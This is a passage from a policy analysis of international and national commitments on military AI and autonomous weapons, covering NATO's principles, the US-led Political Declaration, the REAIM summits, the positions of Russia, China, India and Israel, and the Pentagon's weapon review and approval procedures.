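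A ministry could avoid all this by requiring every munition to destroy itself when it loses its link, but an enemy with a cheap jammer could then defeat the whole stock. The more workable rule is to make the commander decide before launch what the munition does when contact fails, and for how long. She might reasonably let it keep operating for the rest of the hour over empty desert, but she should probably give it no time over the port and the airfield, where she was relying on the operator to notice what the sensor could not detect.

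## Shared principles outside the treaty talks

Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands have also made promises about military AI together with other governments. They adopted a set of principles within NATO in 2021, joined an American-led declaration in 2023, and endorsed the closing document of a summit in Spain in 2026. None of these texts is a treaty. They cover AI throughout the armed forces, including planning software that the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave aside. However, like Britain's JSP 936, they may not cover autonomous weapons that use no AI.

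### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). In it, the allies committed to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (roughly, being able to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off), and bias mitigation (NATO, 2022). The principles apply to the AI applications that NATO and its members develop and consider for deployment.

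Under the second principle, as Security Affairs reproduces it, allies will develop and use AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". The first part is close to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles of 2020, which also leave "appropriate" open to interpretation. The second part, like the UN's principle (b), does not specify who is responsible.

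The word "clear" is an improvement, though. Before the commander sends the radar-hunting munition over the coastal district for six hours, a reviewer could ask everyone involved who is responsible for the mission. If they name different people, the ally has fallen short of the principle, even if the munition hits only military radars. Members can choose how to make responsibility clear, for example through named officials, as in Britain, or mission orders, as in France.

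NATO (2024) announced a revised strategy on 10 July 2024, mainly in response to generative AI. The allies kept the six principles and prioritized putting them into practice. They also named "accountability in human-machine teaming" as an issue needing attention, which suggests that the second principle had not settled it after three years. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO released only a summary with few details on the day of the announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the revision added any procedure for deciding who is responsible.

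NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 as a forum for allies and a focal point for applying the principles. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the board gives guidance, sets limits and helps allies exchange information, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Setting limits sounds like the firmest of these functions, but a forum of allies would probably struggle to impose them on a member that disagreed.

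### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and updated it that November, when 45 other countries joined. Counting the United States, 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024 and 58 by late November. China did not join in November 2023 (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*) and does not seem to have joined since.

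The endorsing states accept that military use of AI needs to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The UN expert group had used almost the same words in 2019. The Declaration adds ten measures, most of them close to what the Pentagon already requires of itself:

- **Senior oversight:** senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons.
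- **Training:** personnel learn the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and exercise appropriate care.
- **Documentation:** the methods and records behind a system are transparent to the relevant personnel, who can audit them.
- **Testing:** each system has an explicit, well-defined use, and engineers test it rigorously for that use.
- **Safeguards:** the state can detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and can shut a system off if necessary.

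The remaining measures include legal reviews and steps against unintended bias. States "should" take all the measures. The endorsing governments also commit to implementing them and releasing appropriate information about how they are doing so, which is the closest any of these texts comes to a reporting duty.

The Declaration lets each government decide who counts as senior and which applications are serious enough to need oversight, whereas Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons. A ministry buying the munition could hardly deny that an explosive weapon has serious consequences, but it could assign the oversight to a procurement official with no command experience.

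The scope is flexible too. According to the Lieber Institute's commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the endorsing states recognise a range of interpretations of both "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy". Their working description of AI, as machines doing tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, is probably broad enough to include recognising an enemy radar, but a government could still defend a narrower reading.

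### The working groups and their disappearance from view

American officials insisted that the Declaration was meant to change what armed forces do. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said after the first plenary meeting that it was important "that this is not just a piece of paper". The State Department hosted the meeting in March 2024, and 161 participants from 46 endorsing states and 14 observer countries spent two days on how to apply the measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

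The endorsing states formed three working groups, described in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered the technical measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care. Austria alone led the group on oversight, including legal reviews and the role of senior officials.

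This division of labour was sensible. An investigator who wants to know why the munition attacked a civil airfield's radar needs the documentation, but will also ask whether anyone tested the weapon near an airfield and which official accepted the result. The groups were to gather ideas for a year and bring them to a second plenary in 2025.

No findings from the groups or record of a second plenary have come to light. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* of capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that another forum take over some of it. The phrase implies that the work has stopped or shrunk, although they did not say so directly.

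The groups may still be active despite their silence, because the United States designed the process for governments to talk behind closed doors. But the United States has turned against similar efforts elsewhere. In December 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, which was adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

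### Three summits on military AI

The third set of commitments comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments. About 2,000 people came to the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023.

In the REAIM (2023) Call to Action, the supporters wrote that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI. This is a promise to try, and it covers decisions but not their effects. The supporters also said, realistically, that oversight must take account of people's limited time and capacities. An operator with four seconds to cancel an attack, for example, can oversee it only in a formal sense.

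Fifty-seven states agreed to the Call to Action, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, put the number at more than 60 in his closing speech. Dawn's 2026 story *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* does not list China among the endorsers at the first two summits, but reports from 2023 agree that China signed in The Hague.

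The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Its supporters accepted that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI, and that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". Because this responsibility extends to effects, it covers strikes that no human specifically chose, which the UN draft's phrase "their decisions" may not cover. The supporters also called for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) counted 61 supporting states. They included the United States but not China.

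The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, about five months late. Its Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical of the three documents. It calls for states and individuals to remain accountable for decisions at every stage of a system's life, "including both actions and omissions", and places legal and ethical responsibility on them "rather than machines and algorithms".

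The reference to omissions makes it easier to hold people accountable for failing to act. An operator who sees the munition turning towards the airfield and does nothing is responsible for that omission. If the ministry never taught him what the turn meant on his screen, that failure is also an omission, for which the ministry is responsible.

The text also lists what governments should do at home. They should train users and familiarise them with a system before they operate it, conduct legal reviews, keep audit trails, and have clear processes for investigations. They should also encourage clear chains of command and a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Responsible AI Senior Officers in Britain's defence ministry already do part of that job.

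Perhaps the most useful recommendation is to give systems defined uses "for which they have been tested and validated". If the engineers had tested the munition only over desert, sending it over the port would fall outside its defined uses. An investigator could establish this from the test records without deciding what human control means.

Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the document on the day. By July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, still without the United States or China. Horowitz and Kahn think uncertainty about relations with Washington made other governments reluctant to sign statements that the great powers might oppose. A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives a reason for not signing that would apply to both powers: military AI is so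 secret that nobody can readily verify compliance, and each country fears that its rivals would break the rules while it kept them.

The document also lost some substance before the summit. An independent commission set up by REAIM made five core recommendations in 2025, and the states took up two of them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). They left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. The Seoul document had at least included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons.

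### What an endorsing state has to do

| Text | Human responsibility | Endorsing states | United States | China | What an endorser takes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles (2021) | "Clear human responsibility shall apply" | All NATO members | Yes | Not a member | Applying the six principles to its AI |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Use within a responsible human chain of command | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No | Implementing ten measures and releasing appropriate information |
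| Call to Action (2023) | "Will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible | 57, or over 60 by the Dutch count | Yes | Yes | No specific measure |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | Humans are responsible for use and effects | 61 | Yes | No | Further talks on possible measures |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | States and individuals bear it | 45 by July 2026 | No | No | An invitation to adopt the listed measures |

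Endorsing the Declaration creates no new legal obligations, and how much a state must do to meet the political commitment depends on what it was already doing. The United States could endorse its own Declaration without changing much, because Directive 3000.09 already provided for testing, training and senior review. A government that had never reviewed a weapon or trained anyone to use military AI would have to set up several procedures to keep its word. The states with the most to do therefore have the fewest experts to do it, which is why the loss of the working groups would matter.

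NATO's principles are vaguer than the Declaration's measures but have a permanent body behind them. Allies also have a practical reason to take them seriously, since their forces may have to fight with each other's systems. The summit documents require the least. The 2026 Pathways to Action uses strong verbs such as "ensure" and "maintain", but it only invites states, companies and others to do these things "as applicable". A government can therefore decline without breaking a promise, which may be why Türkiye, which told the UN expert group that its text created no new legal obligations, was able to endorse the list.

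Supporters can fairly say that such declarations are quick. The UN expert group took nearly nine years to agree on its elements, while the Declaration had 54 endorsers thirteen months after its launch. Declarations are quick partly because objectors can stay away, which also limits their claim to wide membership. Still, CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) noted that the Declaration attracted countries as different as Japan and Libya. Although no single government could block the A Coruña text, the two leading military AI powers were free to ignore it.

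The better argument for working outside the treaty talks is that states can share practical knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn point out that armed forces are already fielding AI under varying policies, or none, and want to learn how to use it safely. At the 2024 plenary, the Pentagon showed other governments its online toolkit for putting AI principles into practice, and Mortelmans said that the United States could learn from Ukraine's experience in war. Officials can use this help long before diplomats agree on a definition. Some states have told the UN Secretary-General that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the rules and undermine more inclusive talks. That risk seems smaller when states exchange training methods or test procedures than when they issue competing statements of principle.

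But someone has to keep organising this kind of exchange, and the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of whether there will be a fourth summit. If there is one, RSIS suggests that governments use it to work on ways to implement safeguards instead of writing another outcome document.

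## What Russia, China, India and Israel commit to

Russia did not sign the first summit's Call to Action. In a June 2026 paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) called such summits "destructive", a way for a narrow circle of states to write standards and impose them on everyone else. Yet Russia, China, India and Israel all accept the main idea in the summit documents, that humans stay responsible for what weapons do, and all four joined the consensus on the guiding principles in 2019. They differ from most American allies mainly over how much anyone outside the state should be able to check.

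### Russia: responsible humans, sovereign methods

At the Review Conference in November 2026, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov repeated that existing law needs no "modernisation or adaptation", according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, but he listed human control among the subjects for further work. A month earlier, in Interfax's *Олег Постников*, his superior, Oleg Postnikov, had explained Russia's view that each state decides for itself what forms human control takes and that the control need not be direct.

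The June paper lists possible forms. A state can make a weapon more reliable, test it in realistic conditions, and let only trained people operate it. It can limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of use, or make sure people can intervene and deactivate the weapon. It can also supervise production, dismantling and disposal.

Several of these measures are close to those in the UN expert group's drafts. But Russia calls them "possible methods" and does not specify which or how many a state must use. A ministry could therefore send the radar-hunting munition over a port for six hours and cite careful factory inspections as its human control. Such inspections are useful, but they don't help anyone decide whether to attack a particular radar.

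According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia's position in the expert group is that the commander or official who assigns the mission and orders its execution is accountable under IHL. This is clearer than the UN draft's phrase "their decisions". The commander of the munition would therefore probably be accountable for the strike on the civil airfield's radar, even though she never chose that target. But Russia rejects any common standard, such as meaningful human control, for deciding whether she had enough control.

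In the June paper, Russia objects to the idea of "responsible" military AI because nobody has settled "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state's use is responsible. This is a fair question, and the American-led Political Declaration doesn't answer it well, since each endorsing government judges its own applications. Russia thinks the state itself should decide. It points out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I neither prescribes how to conduct a legal review nor obliges a state to share the results, and it wants to keep any exchange of information voluntary.

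The paper also helps to explain what the expert group cut from its text in September. Russia had argued that ethics and human rights law did not belong in the discussion, and that "reliability, explainability and traceability" were subjective, non-legal categories. The group dropped all three terms, and Postnikov later praised its report for fully reflecting Russian priorities. The objection to reliability is odd, because Russia puts greater reliability first in its own list of methods of control. If Russia offers reliability as evidence of control, it should be willing to discuss how to establish it.

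At home, Russia has a 2022 concept for how its armed forces develop and use AI weapons, a national AI strategy, and criminal penalties for breaches of IHL. The Lieber Institute describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability, but doesn't mention which office gives approval or what limits apply to a mission. Without such details, nobody outside the armed forces could check whether a launch followed the rules.

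The war in Ukraine shows that human control alone does not protect civilians. Since mid-2025, Russian forces have flown drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam, so the operator keeps control and can abort the attack. According to the Lieber Institute, they have deliberately targeted civilians with these drones. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 per cent increase in civilian casualties over the previous year.

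The institute treats this as evidence against Russia's claim that autonomy improves compliance with the law. The evidence is weak, because a pilot's choice to attack a civilian is not a machine error. It is better evidence against trusting a state to police itself, since the pilot had all the control that campaigners could ask for, and the state he was fighting for had the first duty to prosecute him.

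### Russia at the Review Conference

On 16 November Russia blocked the adoption of the conference's agenda by demanding that observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the news agency DPA. Six hours after proceedings had stopped, the president was still looking for a solution, and Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support", The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia had used similar conditions to force the CCW's 2024 annual meeting into informal mode (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

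Russia's delegate had given the reasons in September, at a preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations. He said that observers had made "accusatory, politicized statements" against parties at earlier meetings, and that the rules of procedure gave non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary. Russia let them take part that week because the meeting was technical, provided they spoke only about their areas of expertise and did not accuse anyone.

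Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The two explanations are similar, since Russia calls such criticism politicisation. The dispute over speaking rights was therefore partly about who may judge a state's conduct.

On the Thursday of the talks, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, some in passages unrelated to the main issues, according to Інше ТВ's *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць»* (2026). On the Friday it kept raising objections and proposing minor amendments, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was deliberately stalling and not acting in good faith, while the Americans were seeking consensus, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла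 возражений*.

On substance, Russia mostly argued that a treaty was premature. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said so five days before the conference, in Interfax's *В МИД РФ надеются на согласование в Женеве аспектов степени контроля*, and named a new mandate for the expert group as Russia's priority.

Vadim Kozyulin of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Kommersant that Russia fears rules written for "killer robots" will also cover highly automated systems already in service. He also compared a hurried treaty to the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which he considers a diplomatic achievement on paper that changed little in practice.

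The worry about existing systems is reasonable, because the expert group's description could include a warship's defence gun that has been in service for decades. But a treaty can describe a weapon broadly and still permit it under conditions. The comparison with the Arms Trade Treaty is less persuasive coming from Russia, which never joined that treaty.

Russia got much of what it wanted, because the conference extended the group's work to 2028 without promising a binding result.

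### China: a prohibition with five conditions

China sounds more favourable to new law. In September, its delegate told the preparatory meeting that his government favoured new rules for emerging technologies. РБК-Украина, citing the Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol in November or were open to one. The United States said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during that month's Asia-Pacific summit.

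But in October China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls the Chinese position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Much of the ambiguity comes from a working paper that China gave the expert group in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

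- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five traits, on the model of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. This prohibition would not cover the radar-hunting munition, which attacks only radars and does not learn. Its maker could also remove a third trait by fitting an off switch. Even a munition that attacked anything that moved would fall outside the prohibition if its software stayed the same throughout the mission.

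An army is unlikely to order a weapon that meets the description, since it might attack the army's own troops and nobody could stop it. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth trait, indiscriminateness, would by itself make the weapon unlawful to use.

A ban on weapons with all five of China's traits would probably not require anyone to give anything up. Other narrow bans can be worth having. The 1995 blinding-laser protocol, for example, covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and states agreed on it before such weapons had spread, but some armed forces were developing those lasers at the time and had to give something up.

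The acceptable class is strict by comparison. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, comply with IHL, and allow people to suspend them at any time. A munition whose data link has been jammed fails the last condition. So does the anti-tank artillery round that the expert group discussed, which nobody can call back after firing. Both weapons fall between the 2022 paper's acceptable and unacceptable classes. China has left open what states should do about such weapons, which include many that armies already own or want.

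In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for humans to be ultimately liable, for accountability mechanisms, and for operators to receive the necessary training. No Chinese military regulation that puts this into effect is well known abroad. The armed forces may have one, but foreign governments cannot use a rule they have not seen to judge whether a Chinese commander had enough control.

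### India: no treaty yet, and a framework for testing AI

An Indian diplomat chaired the expert group when it wrote its first principles, but India has resisted turning them into a treaty. In 2021, sources at the Review Conference named India, Russia and the United States among the states that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to a Reuters report relayed by newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021). In 2023, India was one of four states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

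India objects mostly to the timing and venue of a binding instrument. It considers one premature while states still disagree about what it would regulate, and it wants the work to stay in the CCW. The argument about definitions has weakened since September 2026, when the expert group agreed on a working description.

The Indian armed forces have had a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI since October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. They do not include human responsibility, so an evaluator could find the munition's software robust and secure without asking who would be responsible for a six-hour mission over a coastal district.

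The Indian government announced the framework and its principles, so it has disclosed more than China about how it assesses military AI. But these principles concern the quality of a system and do not specify when a commander may launch an autonomous weapon, or on whose authority.

### Israel: judgment across the life cycle

Israel voted against the October 2026 resolution, as did Russia and the United States. Kozyulin told Kommersant that Israel considers autonomy alone a poor test of lawfulness and looks instead at the conditions in which soldiers use a weapon and how people are involved.

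Israel prefers to describe that involvement as human judgment. In its 2020 commentary on the guiding principles, it said that human judgment will always be part of any process involving these weapons, and that people apply it throughout a weapon's life cycle, from development and testing to the decision to use it. This description is accurate but much less useful as a safeguard, because an engineer's judgment from five years ago counts as well as the commander's. Even if she knows very little about the coastal district on the day, other people will have exercised plenty of judgment in developing and testing the munition.

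Israel has resisted the word "control" since before the expert group existed, when it told CCW meetings that even supporters of "meaningful human control" understood the phrase in different ways. The United States made the same complaint in 2019. In 2025 it added that combining judgment and control into a single standard leaves more room for conflicting interpretations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

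"Judgment" is no more precise than "control", though. In practice, control suggests some power over what the weapon does, and perhaps the power to stop it, whereas a person can exercise judgment and then have no further influence.

Israel has no widely known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In April 2024, the Israeli military responded to press reports about its target-finding software by saying that its directives require analysts to check each proposed target independently. That rule is more specific than anything in Israel's diplomatic papers, but it concerns decision support, and the military described the directives without publishing them.

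### Who gets to judge

Neither side in the treaty debate is a bloc of allies. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, while China at least says it is open to them. Türkiye is a NATO member, but its September statement was close to Russia's position on existing law.

The United States and its allies have not accepted an outside judge either. But the American and British governments have published the rules their officials are supposed to follow, so anyone can compare the American claim that a human is "always" in the loop with the directive. A similar claim by a Russian or Chinese official would be much harder to check.

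Russia has some reason to fear that other states would write the standard and apply it selectively. That is an argument against letting outsiders choose the form of control, but it gives a state no reason to hide the form it has chosen. Russia could keep all the discretion it claims and still publish, for each type of weapon, the longest mission and the widest area a commander may authorise.

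## Reviewing and approving a weapon before it is fielded

The American procedure for approving an autonomous weapon is probably the most detailed that any government has published, and its requirements depend heavily on how the weapon is classified. For example, the same sensor and software for recognising drones and vehicles might be used first in a gun that guards an air base, and later in a long-range munition that hunts military vehicles behind enemy lines. Both weapons need a legal review and testing. The munition would also need two rounds of approval from three senior Pentagon officials, which the gun probably would not.

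### Choosing the label

The US Department of Defense uses the labels semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised for weapons. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and operator-supervised weapons are exempt only for certain defensive tasks.

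The definitions of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons overlap, because the first depends on what users intend a weapon to do and the second on what it can do. A munition that can find and attack targets by itself, but that the armed service plans to use only against targets a person has chosen, seems to fit both. The directive's flow chart goes by intention and exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. In 2026, the chair of the UN expert group said instead that the test was what a system can do.

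Tan gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to engage, so a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly operated as semi-autonomous. A unit that ran short of operators could drop that step, which would make the drone autonomous without any technical change. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt category without approval, but this helps only if they notice that a new procedure has changed the category.

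Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend on how it is used. The department counts missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Tan describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

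Software that suggests targets to a human planner is not a weapon under the directive, so it gets no autonomy label. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Otherwise, a missile can stay in the semi-autonomous category even when the operator approves the software's suggestions without really checking them.

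The manager has an interest in choosing the category that requires the least review. Department guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, and an internal working group can advise on the exemption if a service asks. The directive does not require anyone outside the service to confirm that the weapon is exempt.

### The legal review

A weapon needs a legal review however it is classified. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but Pentagon policy requires each armed service to ensure that lawyers review any weapon it intends to buy or modify. The lawyers must consider domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. If the weapon also needs senior review, the department's General Counsel helps coordinate the legal review.

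Reviewers generally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military objective. Lawyers can often answer these questions for an artillery shell by looking at its design and ordinary use. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the third question depends much more on what the sensor can distinguish and what else is nearby. Lawyers reviewing the base-defence gun would need to know whether medical helicopters fly in its field of fire. For the munition, they would need test results showing how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for an army one, and they might approve it only for areas without civilian traffic.

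Updates complicate the review process because lawyers review one version of a weapon. If engineers retrain the recognition software or add a new kind of vehicle to its target profile, the old review may no longer cover what matters most. The directive requires reviews of modifications, but it doesn't define how large a change must be to count as a modification.

The same directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is sensible because engineers who discover that a weapon attacks buses should be able to fix it within days. But if fixes arrive every week, lawyers must either review the weapon continually or treat most changes as too small to matter. It would be better for each review to list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new type of target or new surroundings. A weapon that learns during a mission is even harder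 to review because it has no fixed version, so lawyers could examine only the limits on what it can learn.

### Ten days for a counter-drone weapon

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons and equipment. Lawyers should generally complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim or conditional approval.

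The memorandum responds to a real problem, because unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and a base remains exposed while it waits months for a defence. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force says that slow approvals are unacceptable against a threat that moves so fast.

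Ten days should be enough when a second service buys a jammer that the first has already reviewed, but it is probably too short for a new gun that selects its own targets near a civil airport. The lawyers' main protection is that the ten days begin only once they have the "necessary information", so they could reasonably refuse to start without test data.

The larger concern is that the process gives a doubtful official good reason to approve. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade site, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. The announcement describes no similar duty to explain an approval.

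A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), it also sends completed legal reviews to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. It removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy's help. These changes may only be tidying, since a footnote says the new version removes references to the deputy's post, but the task force, whose job is to speed things up, now handles the paperwork for legal reviews.

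The department's announcement also said that the memorandum does not authorise violations of law or change the rules on using counter-drone systems. The memorandum still affects autonomous weapons more than it appears to, because many counter-drone guns are exempt from the senior review. The legal and safety reviews are among the main checks left for those guns.

### The senior review and its exemptions

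The directive's flow chart contains four questions. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition without the senior review. The answers for the manager's two weapons are below.

| Question | Base-defence gun | Vehicle-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or will its users employ it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that attacks only objects, to defend a crewed platform or staffed base against sudden or massed attack? | Yes | No, it attacks far from anything it could defend |
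| Is it a supervised weapon that attacks only objects, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | Not needed | No, it carries a warhead |
| Result | Ordinary acquisition | Two senior reviews |

The gun and the munition differ on the second question. The gun is exempt because it shoots at drones attacking a base, and an operator watches it and can stop it. It would lose the exemption if its users also wanted it to fire at people approaching the fence, because the exemption covers only what the department calls "materiel" targets. The munition uses the same sensor and software, but the manager can't rely on the gun's approval. The gun never went through the senior review, and a modified version of such a weapon needs its own review unless its intended use is exempt.

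He could avoid the senior review by having an operator select each convoy before launch, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. That would be a real restriction if the software prevented the munition from attacking anything else, but a much weaker one if the autonomous mode remained and the only safeguard was an instruction in the manual not to use it.

The exemptions are broader than the gun example suggests. When the directive came out in 2023, Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could use an autonomous cannon to defend itself against tanks without senior approval. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

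The 2023 edition also extended the base-defence exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects. Breaking Defense noted that if the network failed, such a weapon could still fire with no human watching. It might still count as supervised even if nobody could stop it, because the definition depends on whether the weapon's design lets an operator intervene.

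### What the approving officials must see

The munition's first senior review comes before formal development, which for major programmes begins at "Milestone B", when a project moves on from maturing its technology. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive does not cover earlier scientific work and field experiments. The manager could therefore spend years building and flying prototypes before any senior official had to approve the project.

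Three officials must then approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who replaces the research official.

At the first review, reviewers must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to "non-targets", and minimises failures. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the munition, they need evidence of how it would avoid buses and ambulances.

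By the second review, tests must have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Training and interfaces must be ready, lawyers must have finished their own review, and the service needs a way to monitor changes in how and where soldiers use the weapon. The risk to non-targets is no longer a separate item. If tests showed that the munition confused fuel tankers with missile launchers, the officials would probably hear of it under reliability or legality, but nobody would have to address the risk to non-targets specifically. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, and leaves the research official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

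After approval, the munition needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The comparison is with the version the officials approved, so ten small updates could together require a new review, and somebody has to keep track of them. Three of ten officials surveyed by congressional auditors did not know whether their AI projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

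In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and officials have since declined to discuss individual cases. At least until then, the Pentagon had relied only on how it classified weapons and on the ordinary reviews.

### Tests and the office that checks them

The senior officials rely heavily on testing, which can mislead them if the test range differs from the battlefield. A munition that finds every tank on an empty desert range may do badly in a town full of delivery vans, smoke and decoys. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to prevent this by setting standards for realistic tests and approving test plans for major programmes and others the director's office chooses to oversee. The office also directs much of the data collection and retesting that follow a software change.

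In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He described some of its work as redundant and not required by statute. The armed services have their own test teams. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that the department's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

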